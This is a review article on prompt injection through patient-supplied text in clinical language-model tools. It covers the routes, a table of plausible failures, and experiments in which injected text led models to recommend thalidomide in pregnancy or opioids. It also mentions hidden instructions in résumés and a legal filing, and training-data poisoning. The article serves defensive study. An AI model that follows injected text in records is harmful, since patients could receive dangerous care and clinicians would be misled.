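# Prompt injection through patient-supplied text in clinical language model systems

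## What prompt injection is and how clinical systems use language models

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input to make the model depart from the task its operator set. The term dates from 2022, and the problem affects any software that feeds outside text to a model. Language models take in text and produce more text, and hospitals, clinics and health companies use them to summarize records, sort patients by urgency, draft notes and assign billing codes. Much of the text these models read comes from patients or passes through them, including portal messages, uploaded records, transcribed speech and referral letters from other clinics. Hospitals cannot prevent prompt injection by withholding this text, because reading it is often the software's purpose.

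### What the model receives

A clinic might use a language model to summarize patients' messages for the nurses who answer them. For each message, the software assembles an input that starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions the clinic or its vendor wrote in advance. These instructions state the tool's purpose, the format of the answer and anything the model should leave out. The clinician's request comes next and may be only a click on a button. The patient's message comes last. The software joins these parts and splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the model receives one long sequence. The model calculates a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. The clinic's instructions and the patient's message enter this calculation in the same way.

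Many clinical systems also use retrieval, in which the software searches a store of documents and adds apparently relevant text to the model's input before the model answers. *MPIB*, a benchmark for prompt injection in medicine (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), lists hospitals' own knowledge bases, guideline collections and the scientific literature among the usual sources. Retrieval can tie answers more closely to the evidence, but it also fills the input with text that the clinician did not choose and may never see. Lee and colleagues note that systems tend to trust this text by default.

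Developers add markers to show whether each stretch of text came from the operator, the user or an outside source, and they train models to give the operator's text more authority. But the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a text and found that the markers do not reliably separate sources in those representations.

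### Why the comparison with SQL injection only half works

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, published a warning about prompt injection in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data" inside a prompt.

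SQL injection, the attack in the title, is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A poorly written web application takes whatever a visitor types into a form, pastes it into an SQL command and sends the result to the database. If the visitor typed SQL, the database runs it, and in bad cases the visitor can read or change everything stored there.

Prompt injection does resemble SQL injection. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many weaknesses of language model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and likens this to the flaw behind SQL injection. The NCSC had suggested two years before its warning that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", as the security company Malwarebytes recalled in *Prompt injection is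 a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

SQL injection and prompt injection differ in their remedies. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with blanks in it and send the values for those blanks separately. The database never treats a value as part of the command. This works because a database engine already distinguishes between instructions it carries out and values it stores. A language model makes no such distinction and only calculates the next token from a sequence of tokens. Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to prefer the operator's instructions, or scan for suspicious passages, and David C accepts that such measures can make an attack harder. But an injection can still succeed, because these measures don't give the model the distinction it lacks. NIST and the NCSC therefore don't really disagree,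 since NIST describes the cause that the two attacks share and the NCSC describes how their remedies differ.

David C predicts, without offering a proof, that with current technology prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using them on their behalf. For example, a model that reads an incoming referral letter may have access to the whole patient record, while the sender has access to none of it. Developers can close this kind of hole in ordinary software, but David C argues that the operator of a language model can only make the trick less likely and limit what it achieves, and that the task may be a poor use for a language model if an organisation cannot tolerate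 the remaining risk. This is a stronger statement than most security advice, and it is directly relevant to deciding which clinical tasks a hospital should give to a language model.

### Direct, indirect and persuasive injection

Prompt injection is direct when the person using the model types the injected text, and indirect when the text sits inside a document or message that the model reads while working for someone else. A patient who types an injection into a symptom-checking chatbot is the chatbot's user, so the injection is direct. If the same patient puts those words in a portal message that a hospital's model summarizes for a nurse, the injection is indirect, and the nurse may not know that anything is wrong. Most patient-supplied text in hospital systems reaches the model in this second way. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues,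 2026) gives the example of instructions inside imported clinical notes, which a documentation system connected to the health record would later process.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so a stranger can influence someone else's system remotely. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user.

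Persuasive injection is defined by its content and can arrive by either route. The text states a false clinical judgment, guideline or study for the model to accept, rather than giving it an order. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) distinguish text that instructs a system from text that persuades it, and illustrate persuasion with an exam-style case of a newborn exposed to HIV. The correct recommendation was preventive medication, but after the researchers added one note attributing a different view to expert consensus, the system recommended reassurance instead.

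Published definitions differ on whether a note that misinforms the model without instructing it counts as prompt injection. Goh and colleagues define an injection as input that the model interprets as instructions, which would exclude such a note. Sakib and colleagues define it by the attacker's purpose, so any text inserted to change the output qualifies. The wider definition suits medicine better. Clinical records are full of assessments and recommendations that a model ought to take seriously, and a false one looks much like the entries around it. Defences designed to find instructions tend to miss it because it contains none.

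Persuasion also exposes a second limit of the SQL comparison. Even if a model had a perfect boundary between instructions and data, so that an order hidden in a referral letter had no effect, a false guideline in the same letter would still get through, because it is data and the model's task is to draw conclusions from data. Similarly, parameterised queries do not stop a database from storing a false blood pressure.

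### Jailbreaking, poisoning and honest mistakes

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained about. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past restrictions on what a model will produce, for instance by framing a request for dangerous medical advice as fiction. In an indirect injection, the user is a clinician who wants an ordinary summary and gets a corrupted one. The categories overlap somewhat, since NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks and notes that an attacker can inject one to override the system prompt.

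Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the text from which developers train a model. This damages the model itself and can affect every organisation that uses it. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical misinformation in only 0.001% of training tokens made a model more likely to generate harmful medical text. Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and affects only the inputs that contain the injected text. Some researchers, including Lee and colleagues, also call false documents "poisoned" when they are in a store that a system searches. Those documents reach the model through retrieval while it is in use, so they are a form of indirect injection.

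A patient who misremembers a dose or overstates pain in the hope of an earlier appointment is not injecting a prompt. The model does its task on bad information, as a nurse might. Its output can still be wrong, and Sakib and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models accepted false details in clinical notes as true. One way to distinguish such errors from injection is that an exaggerating patient supplies false findings, whereas a persuasive injection supplies a conclusion that the model should have drawn from the findings itself. Intent also matters, but the text doesn't show it. A patient might copy a wrong guideline from a website in good faith, in words identical to a deliberate injection. An experiment on how models handle false guidelines is therefore informative about patient safety even if nobody ever attacks a hospital this way.

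### Three tasks, and the software that performs them

Summarization is the most general clinical use of language models. The model reads part of the record, such as past notes, letters, test results or a run of portal messages, and produces a short account of it. A clinician then reads the account before the original, or instead of it. Some summaries also go to clinicians elsewhere, such as a discharge summary sent to the patient's family doctor, who has to plan further care from it. Anyone who doubts a summary can check it against the source, but that requires the reading the summary was meant to save.

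Triage means sorting patients by urgency. The model reads a description of symptoms from a web form, a message, a chat or a nurse's notes on arrival, sometimes along with age, history and vital signs. Its output may be a level on a five-point scale or a recommended next step, such as the emergency department, a same-day appointment or care at home. In emergency department triage, one of the uses that Goh and colleagues name, a nurse normally reviews the output before it affects the queue. When patients use a tool directly, they may be the only people who read its advice. *Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025), written by a general practitioner, lists triage among the patient-facing jobs for which health services are deploying AI agents with speech recognition.

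Coding turns notes into entries from a standard list. In the American version of the ICD-10 classification, for example, type 2 diabetes without complications becomes E11.9. The model usually reads a finished note or discharge summary, so the patient's words reach it second-hand, as an earlier author or program recorded them. Coding staff or clinicians may check the suggested codes. Insurers and public payers then use the codes to decide what to pay, and the diagnoses stay in the record, where later clinicians and other software will find them.

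One product can do several of these jobs in a row. An ambient scribe, for example, is software that transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note. According to the second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, these products may also take in information from health records, generate summaries and letters, link terms to clinical codes, fill in parts of the record and suggest referrals. The patient speaks for much of the recording, so all of these outputs draw on patient-supplied text. NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve the outputs before anything further happens. It updated the guidance to a third version in July 2026, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS* by the law firm Bird & Bird.

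An agent is a language model that can take actions through software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts agents with models that take one input and return one output. An agent keeps a memory between steps, makes plans and uses outside tools, and its actions change something in the world. The results of each action then go back into its input. In Armitage's example, an agent with access to a patient's record processes an incoming letter, arranges the appropriate investigations and books a consultation. A letter that misleads a model that only writes summaries produces a bad summary, which a clinician may still catch, but a letter that misleads an agent can affect anything the agent has permission to change. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

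Government advice on agents has since become more specific. The NCSC co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies tell organisations to anticipate how an agent could go wrong, and to consider whether cutting back a low-value repetitive process would be safer than giving it to an agent. In August 2026 the NCSC urged organisations to limit agents' access, monitor their activity and be able to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

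## How each kind of patient-supplied text reaches the model, and what it could change

Patient-supplied text reaches clinical models mainly through portal messages, uploaded records, transcribed speech and referral letters. Hospitals and software companies have described their systems in enough detail to show who can add text through each route, and often whether a person reads it before it reaches the model. There is much less evidence of injected text arriving by these routes, so most of the failures described here are inferences from how the systems work. They are plausible, but nobody knows how common they are.

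### Portal messages

A patient portal is a website or app where patients see their results and write to their clinicians. Clinicians across the BJC and Washington University health system in St. Louis receive more than 5 million portal messages a year. Epic, which makes the system's record software, also supplies a tool that helps answer them. According to WashU IT, the university's technology office, the tool reads the incoming message and relevant parts of the patient's record, then drafts a reply for a clinician to review, edit or discard. The model can write the draft before anyone has opened the message, but a clinician still decides what the patient receives.

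Someone other than the patient may write messages from the patient's account. Relatives and other carers do this often enough that a test system at Johns Hopkins University, described in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, 2026), used a model to identify who wrote each message. The model also separated clinical requests from administrative ones, flagged urgent messages and drafted replies. It sometimes attributed a patient's message to a carer because the patient had mentioned a spouse. *Unintended consequences of online consultations* (Turner, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of patients and staff at English general practices, found that receptionists completed online consultation forms for people who could not use them.

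A corrupted draft reply must pass review by a clinician, who can compare it with the patient's message. Clinicians also seem somewhat suspicious of these drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that few clinicians in live pilots used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them.

Sorting the inbox carries more risk, because the order of the messages determines when someone reads them. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) presents models that rank messages by urgency, comparing them two at a time. The paper warns that a low-ranked message could stay at the bottom and wait longer than usual. Some health systems limit this delay by requiring a reply to every message within 72 hours. A patient who uses an injection to move one message up also moves other patients' messages down, which may harm people who had nothing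 to do with the injection.

In some services, a person no longer reads the patient's request first. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* reports that patients of more than 200 practices and primary care networks can describe their symptoms, get an instant triage result and book an appointment. Previously, a receptionist or doctor triaged requests from the practice's inbox, typically within 24 hours. Digital Health describes the tool only as AI, so it may not be a language model, but a language model in its place would act on a patient's words before any staff saw them.

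Portal messages also remain stored after the exchange ends. Gleason's test system used several years of stored messages, and a tool that searches the record for context could retrieve an old one.

### Uploaded records

Patients bring in PDFs and scans from other clinics, and hospitals fetch records directly through exchange networks such as Epic's Care Everywhere. Many records still arrive by fax. The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals process 8,000 to 9,000 faxes a day, according to Penn Medicine (2025), and an AI system now automates their intake and filing. Filing by hand was slow, but someone at least glanced at each document.

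Models then read what the hospital has filed. UNC Health (2026) is introducing a summary tool called Evidently, which takes in UNC Health's Epic records, outside records from Care Everywhere and scanned documents. Staff also use it to process referrals and prepare requests for insurer approval. HMH Maestro (2026), a site for staff who use Epic's software, describes a feature that summarizes a patient's past notes, including outside ones, 36 hours before a scheduled appointment. The clinician may therefore see the summary before any of the documents it summarizes.

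The text in an imported record may come from a clinician at another hospital, the patient who carried the file, or anyone who handled it in between. The receiving clinician cannot easily tell whether a PDF has been changed since the first hospital issued it. HiddenLayer, a security company, has described imported records steering a clinical scribe. Exchange networks reduce the opportunity for tampering because the patient never holds the file. But they pass on whatever the other hospital's record contains, which may include text that hospital received from the patient.

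Hospitals keep these documents for later clinicians, so an injected passage could sit unread for years and then affect a summary that somebody requests for an unrelated reason.

### Transcribed speech

*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes the two stages of an ambient scribe. Speech recognition software first turns the recording into a transcript and labels each utterance as the patient's or the clinician's. A language model then turns the transcript into a structured note, which often goes to the record system. The model works mainly from the transcript, so errors in the first stage carry into the second. Doses are a particular concern because the software has only the spoken drug name and cannot check it against the packet.

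Anyone within earshot can add words to the transcript, including a relative or an interpreter. The clinician hears those words too, which is an advantage over the written routes, but doesn't normally read the transcript before it reaches the model. The speaker labels are also a weak point, because if the software attributes a patient's remark to the clinician, the model receives a layperson's belief as a professional judgment. The effect would resemble that of a persuasive injection, even though nobody intended one.

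Scribes then add their summary of the consultation to the patient's health record, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (2025). Some systems produce more than a note. *MDwAIstScheduler* (2026) presents a belt-worn device that turns a physician's remarks during a blood pressure visit into a draft diagnosis, a prescription and test orders. The physician signs or edits these after "seconds of review". Only the structured entries leave the device, so the chart does not include the words that led to them.

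Human review catches many mistakes. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch than additions. In a simulation of two commercial scribes, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) found errors in 31 of 44 draft notes, most often omissions. Biro suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors to notice because the clinician has to remember what the patient said, which is harder after seeing several other patients.

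There appears to be no published test of injection through speech into a clinical scribe. The closest research is on general-purpose models that process audio directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that audio can act as both data and instructions for such a model at the same time. This does not fully apply to a two-stage scribe, whose language model receives only the speech recognition software's transcript. It would become more relevant if scribe makers adopted models that process the recording itself.

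### Referral letters

*We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* (Digital Health, 2026), by Yvette Khozam, chief pharmacy information officer at two NHS trusts in Essex, gives the most concrete published account of this route. It describes a referral letter emailed to a hospital whose system cannot exchange data with the sender's. Someone copies the letter and pastes it into the record. The pasted text can contain instructions that people cannot see, and a scribe that reads the record before drafting a note may follow them, whether someone planted them or they "arrived through messy formatting". The note could then be wrong in a way too slight for anyone to notice, or patient data could go to the wrong place.

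Khozam's scenario is hypothetical, but it is useful because it shows how an injection can get past a person who handles the letter before the model does. That person can read every visible word of the letter and still paste in text they haven't seen.

Khozam proposes connecting the systems so that nobody needs to copy and paste. That would probably remove some stray formatting, but it would do little about a false conclusion in the letter's visible text, which would also pass through a direct connection. Connected systems can also deliver text to a model with less human handling, as with the summaries of outside notes at UNC Health and HMH Maestro.

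Staff at the Mayo Clinic used to process faxed referrals by hand. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic triages patient referrals with AI*, a generative AI system now pulls information from several documents, summarizes it and flags urgent cases, and staff review the output for accuracy. This review protects patients only if staff check the output against the original documents. If they check an urgency flag against the system's own summary, they may miss an error because the summary contains a matching one.

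Referral letters are also a natural place for persuasive injection, because the sender is usually a clinician whose opinion carries weight.

### What could go wrong in each task

The table pairs each of the four routes with summarization, triage and coding. Every entry is an inference, including the estimates of who would notice and when.

| Route | Task | Plausible failure | Who might notice, and how soon |
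|---|---|---|---|
| Portal message | Summarization | The summary leaves out a symptom | The nurse, at once, if they open the message; otherwise the patient, when the reply misses the point |
| Portal message | Triage | The message ranks too high or too low | Too high: the clinician who opens it. Too low: the patient, after waiting or getting worse |
| Portal message | Coding | A diagnosis that only the patient has asserted enters the note and then the bill | A coder, within days, if they look for a clinician's finding; otherwise an auditor, months later |
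| Uploaded record | Summarization | A past result or allergy disappears, or a false diagnosis appears | The clinician, at the visit, if the patient contradicts the summary; otherwise perhaps nobody until a treatment depends on it |
| Uploaded record | Triage | A false history changes the urgency level | The triage nurse, the same day, if the examination disagrees |
| Uploaded record | Coding | An old or false diagnosis becomes a current one | A coder or an insurer's reviewer, weeks or months later |
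| Transcribed speech | Summarization | The note omits a finding or records a patient's belief as the clinician's | The clinician, the same day, if they read the draft carefully |
| Transcribed speech | Triage | A phone call receives the wrong urgency level | A nurse on the call, at once; if no member of staff is listening, the patient |
| Transcribed speech | Coding | The note describes a more complex visit than the one that took place | The clinician, when signing; a coder was not in the room and probably could not tell |
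| Referral letter | Summarization | The sender's false conclusion replaces the findings | The specialist, at the first appointment, days or weeks later |
| Referral letter | Triage | The patient moves up or down the waiting list | Up: the specialist, at the appointment. Down: the patient or the referring doctor, after a long wait |
| Referral letter | Coding | A suspected diagnosis becomes a confirmed one | A coder, if they compare the letter with the clinic's own note; otherwise a later clinician |

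Clinicians tend to correct an urgency level that is too high, because they see the patient sooner. A level that is too low is more dangerous because it keeps the patient away from the people who could spot the mistake. A safety check that samples only the cases a model flagged as urgent would miss these errors.

Coding errors take the longest to surface and are the furthest from the patient. Hospitals already use models for coding. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ProFees, an Oracle Health system now in production, which assigns the codes that US clinicians use to bill for visits. Epic suggests codes to professional and hospital coders, who make the final choice. A coder can check whether the note supports a code, but usually cannot check whether the note is true.

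No published test of injection into billing codes appears to exist either. Six of the twelve combinations in the table therefore rest on reasoning alone: all three that start with speech, and coding from each of the written routes. The other six have some indirect support from experiments. For example, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues places injected text in clinical questions and retrieved documents, then grades the harm in the answers, but its questions are very different from the messages in a hospital inbox.

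### Motives and accidents

Patients sometimes try to jump the queue. For *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* (2025), Pather, Mash and van Hoving interviewed 20 senior doctors in South Africa. The doctors reported that some patients had learned which complaints would get them a more urgent triage category. Doctors would realise during the consultation that the complaint and the category did not match, but usually found it easier to treat the patient than to argue. One interviewee described letters in which general practitioners referred weeks-old back injuries as emergencies. Nurses also sometimes gave a more urgent category to someone they knew.

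This study is good evidence of the motive, though the evidence comes from doctors and not from interviews with patients. A nurse did the sorting, so no injection was involved. There is no documented case of a patient using injected text to be seen sooner, so that step is conjecture.

Outside medicine, some job applicants already hide text in their résumés to influence screening software. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injected text in about 1% of them. The share spiked in 2024 and then fell slightly, but the number of such résumés kept growing as applications increased. More than 90% of the injected passages contained professional content, such as lists of skills or invented experience, for the software to count in the applicant's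 favour, rather than instructions.

The 1% figure should not be applied to hospitals. A job applicant can send the same résumé to hundreds of strangers and loses little if one of them notices, whereas a patient usually has to face a clinician whose help they need. But the study shows that ordinary people will do this when they suspect software is reading. It also suggests that a hospital looking only for hidden instructions would miss most of what people write.

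In 2026 a Connecticut court also found concealed instructions in the filings of a person suing the New York Bariatric Group, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The instructions told any AI system reviewing the filings to favour that person's side. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* notes that no security tool found the text; a person examined the filing because it looked odd.

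A third party might alter a document to harm a patient or to get something in the patient's name. A relative in a dispute with the patient might have the motive and access to the file. This is conjecture, and no such case involving a clinical language model appears to be on record.

The financial motive for higher codes is well documented, but the parties disagree about who is inflating them. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) rejects claims that hospitals and doctors are using AI to inflate their codes, and attributes part of the rise in coded severity to changes in the coding guidelines. It blames insurers, citing a 2025 finding by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that inflated coding contributed to $40 billion in Medicare overpayments. The association represents hospitals, so it has an interest in who is blamed.

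The use of injection to get higher billing codes is conjecture. It is unlikely in a provider's own software, because a provider that wants higher codes can configure the software to choose them. Injection would make more sense when the provider's notes go to a model that someone else runs, such as one an insurer uses to review claims.

Some injections could happen by accident. Clinical writing is full of instructions for human readers, such as a note in a corrected laboratory report to disregard the previous result, or a request in a discharge letter for the family doctor to stop a drug. A model could apply these instructions to its own task and, for example, drop the earlier result from a summary that was supposed to show the trend. Hidden text can also be a harmless leftover of formatting, which is common enough in résumés that Zhang and colleagues designed their detection methods to separate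 it from deliberate manipulation. Nobody has shown that either kind of accident has changed a clinical output, but accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, and hospitals handle far more ordinary letters than malicious ones.

### How widely models read records

An injected passage in a record has no effect until a model reads it, and models now read records routinely. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live* reports Epic's claim that 85% of its customers use its generative AI. That figure counts organisations and doesn't measure how often clinicians use the tools.

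In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals that answers questions about a single patient's record and links each claim to its source. Between September 2025 and early August 2026, 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks on the records of 37,002 patients. Duke opened Scout to 8,306 clinicians' accounts in July 2026, and within two weeks weekly users rose from 317 to 1,299.

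Summarization was the most common request, at 40.4% of tasks. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, but published examples of user prompts include requests for an emergency triage level and ICD codes. One tool can therefore handle all three tasks in the table. Users can also include outside records from Care Everywhere.

For the less intensive four-fifths of users, the median task used about 390,000 tokens. Some of that was probably the same text processed in several steps, but it is still far more than a clinician would reread to check an answer.

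Scout's links to its sources make checking easier, but a quick check can still miss some errors. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task found that the model occasionally misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the error. Duke fixed it before the task went into clinical use. This was an ordinary model mistake, but a wrong dose caused by an injection would look the same to a reviewer.

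Scout kept no memory between tasks during the study, so an injected passage that affected one answer could not influence the next through the tool itself. It could do so through the record if a clinician saved the answer there. About 14.5% of tasks were requests for a clinical document or note, which clinicians often save.

### How a wrong note persists

Suppose a referral letter states a diagnosis that the patient doesn't have. A model includes it in a draft note and a busy clinician signs the draft, so the diagnosis now appears in both the letter and a signed note. When another model summarizes the record a year later, it may cite the signed note. Anyone who follows the citation finds a genuine entry by a colleague and has little reason to look further back. Correcting the letter would leave the error in the signed note.

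Khozam warns that once an error enters the record as fact, all later systems and clinicians will rely on it. Khozam wants hospitals to label every AI-generated entry with its origin so they can find affected records later.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) measured part of this process in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of records that predate language models, and for each admission chose a diagnosis that the record did not contain. One model rewrote a passage from a note in neutral terms to make a control version, then added the diagnosis to that passage as an unconfirmed possibility. A second model read the whole record once with each version, and each time wrote the hospital-course section of a discharge summary. The researchers counted the diagnosis as carried forward only if it appeared in the summary of the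 altered record but not in the control summary.

The main model carried forward 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main condition and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rates for five other models ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. Summaries almost always presented a carried-forward diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% of summaries stated one as confirmed. When a different model wrote the false entries, the rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%, apparently because its additions were shorter.

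The usual quality scores for whole summaries did not change detectably, so a hospital relying on them to monitor its summaries would have seen nothing wrong.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 had carried forward, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even a hedged false diagnosis can affect care.

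Liu and colleagues also inserted AI-written summaries into the records without adding deliberate errors. The later summaries got slightly worse, and the decline grew with the amount of inserted text. It was about half as large as the normal variation between two runs on the same record. Copied human notes and standard filler of the same length had little effect. Copied notes that a model had reworded also had little effect, which suggests that the content of the AI summaries caused the decline, rather than their style.

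The experiment did not test an attack, since the false entries were tentative and contained no instructions. The researchers ran open-weight models locally, so the rates may not hold for the systems hospitals buy. But the experiment is close to the situation Khozam describes, and its results are milder than the claim that everyone downstream builds on the error, because in most cases the next summary left out the false diagnosis.

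Records get read more than once, however. If each summary had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating the diagnosis, the chance that at least one of five summaries repeated it would be about 76%. Summaries of the same record are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but it would still rise with each reading. How far back a tool searches also matters. Duke replaced Scout's option to search a patient's entire history with a two-year window, mainly to save money, but the change also makes an old false entry less likely to come up by default. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand.

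Liu and colleagues tested a single pass and did not put the new summaries back into the record for another model to read, as happens whenever a clinician saves a drafted note. No one has yet measured whether false entries gradually disappear or gain support over several rounds.

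## Controlled experiments on single models given injected clinical text

In most experiments on prompt injection in medicine, researchers give one model a clinical question with injected text and compare its answer with the one it gives without that text. The results leave little doubt that injected text can change medical advice, sometimes in ways that could kill a patient. But reported success rates range from under 2% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up the test and defined success.

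### Treatment advice in a patient's chat

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025; not the Lee and colleagues who built the MPIB benchmark) simulated patients asking a chatbot for treatment. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times on three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), both with and without injected text. This gave 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls.

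Each dialogue had six turns. At the third turn, the patient asked for treatment, and the researchers' software added the injected text to that message. The model gave its main recommendation at the fourth turn, the patient asked about safety at the fifth, and the model gave follow-up advice at the sixth. In seven scenarios, the injected text used details of the patient's case to promote red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone. In the other five, it cited invented research or guidelines to support choices that the team's clinicians rated extremely harmful. One of these was thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient with nausea.

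An injection counted as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. This happened in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%), compared with four of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe advice in every injected dialogue. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 and never recommended thalidomide.

The models still gave the unsafe advice at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 dialogues, even though the patient had just asked whether it was safe. Haiku again did better, repeating the advice in 14 of 36 dialogues, while the other two models repeated it in more than 80% of theirs. The result is less clear for opioids because the injection does not account for all of the inappropriate advice. The models repeated the opioid advice in 18 of 36 injected dialogues, but they also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of 36 controls.

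The paper's results by level of harm appear to contain a mistake. The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% for extremely harmful advice, which is 33 of 36 dialogues. But the scenario table lists five extreme-harm scenarios, which make 45 dialogues when each is run three times on three models. The table also lists four high-harm scenarios, which make 36 dialogues, but the paper reports 42 of 45.

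The paper seems to have swapped the labels for extreme harm and high harm. Haiku failed to follow the injection six times, three in the thalidomide scenario, which is extreme-harm, and three in high-harm scenarios that involved opioids for a cough. That fits 42 of 45 for extreme harm and 33 of 36 for high harm. If so, the correct rate for the most dangerous advice is 93.3%. The difference is too small to change any conclusion, but other writers are likely to quote the figure in the abstract.

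In October 2025 the team tested the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, with five runs each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four. No model recommended it in the control runs. Five runs give only a rough estimate, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48% at the 95% confidence level. The team also tested only one scenario, with a refined version of the attack. Still, the best commercial models of late 2025 could be led to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy, a clear medical error.

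This experiment only partly represents patient-supplied text, because the researchers added the injection after the patient had written the message and before the model received it. For the flagship models, they simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension. The attacker is a third party, and the patient is the victim. A hospital that checked its incoming records would not find the injection, because it never enters a record.

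The injected words also arrived as part of the user's own message, and developers train models to do what users ask. A clinician's tool receives a portal message or referral letter as material to read, so the model should give any instructions in it less weight. The results of Lee, Jun and colleagues therefore apply most directly to chatbots that advise patients, and are weaker evidence about a tool that summarizes letters for a doctor.

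### A benchmark that separates success from serious harm

Lee and colleagues released the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (MPIB) in February 2026. Of its 9,697 items, 1,226 contain injected text (644 direct injections and 582 indirect ones). The rest are ordinary medical questions, or questions with some details obscured. Researchers can use these to measure, among other things, how often a model needlessly refuses to help.

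The direct items start from medical exam questions, and 600 of the 644 concern emergency triage. The indirect items start from questions about published research, and almost all concern evidence and guidelines. Each indirect item comes with documents for the model to read, at least one of which the researchers altered. Many of the altered documents distort or invent evidence, so they are closer to persuasive injection than to orders. Because the direct and indirect items also differ in topic and in the kind of injected text, the benchmark can't isolate the effect of the route.

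Lee and colleagues tested 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. Some were general-purpose and some had extra medical training. They used a held-out tenth of the benchmark, which contained 67 direct and 64 indirect injections, so a single answer changes a model's rate for either type by about 1.5 percentage points.

A second language model, the judge, then gave each answer a severity score from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). A score of 2 means that the answer could mislead someone, and a score of 3 means that it could cause serious harm. The benchmark has two main measures, which apply different cut-offs to the same scores:

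- Attack success rate = answers scoring 2 or more ÷ all injected cases
- High-severity harm rate = answers scoring 3 or more ÷ all injected cases

Lee and colleagues call the second measure the Clinical Harm Event Rate. The two measures can differ widely, as they did for Qwen-2.5-72B, a general-purpose model. Under indirect injection, 34 of its 64 answers scored 2 or more, an attack success rate of 53.1%. Only five scored 3 or more, a Clinical Harm Event Rate of 7.8%. The other 29 answers were misleading but not, according to the judge, seriously dangerous. Someone who saw only the attack success rate might think that half of the altered documents had put a patient at risk.

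The two measures were much closer under direct injection, where the same model had an attack success rate of 77.6% and a high-severity harm rate of 65.7%. Across all 13 models without added defences, the high-severity harm rate ranged from 64.2% to 98.5% for direct injection and from 1.6% to 64.1% for indirect injection. The items may partly explain this gap, since a wrong answer to a triage question can leave an emergency untreated, while a wrong answer about the strength of a study may never affect a patient.

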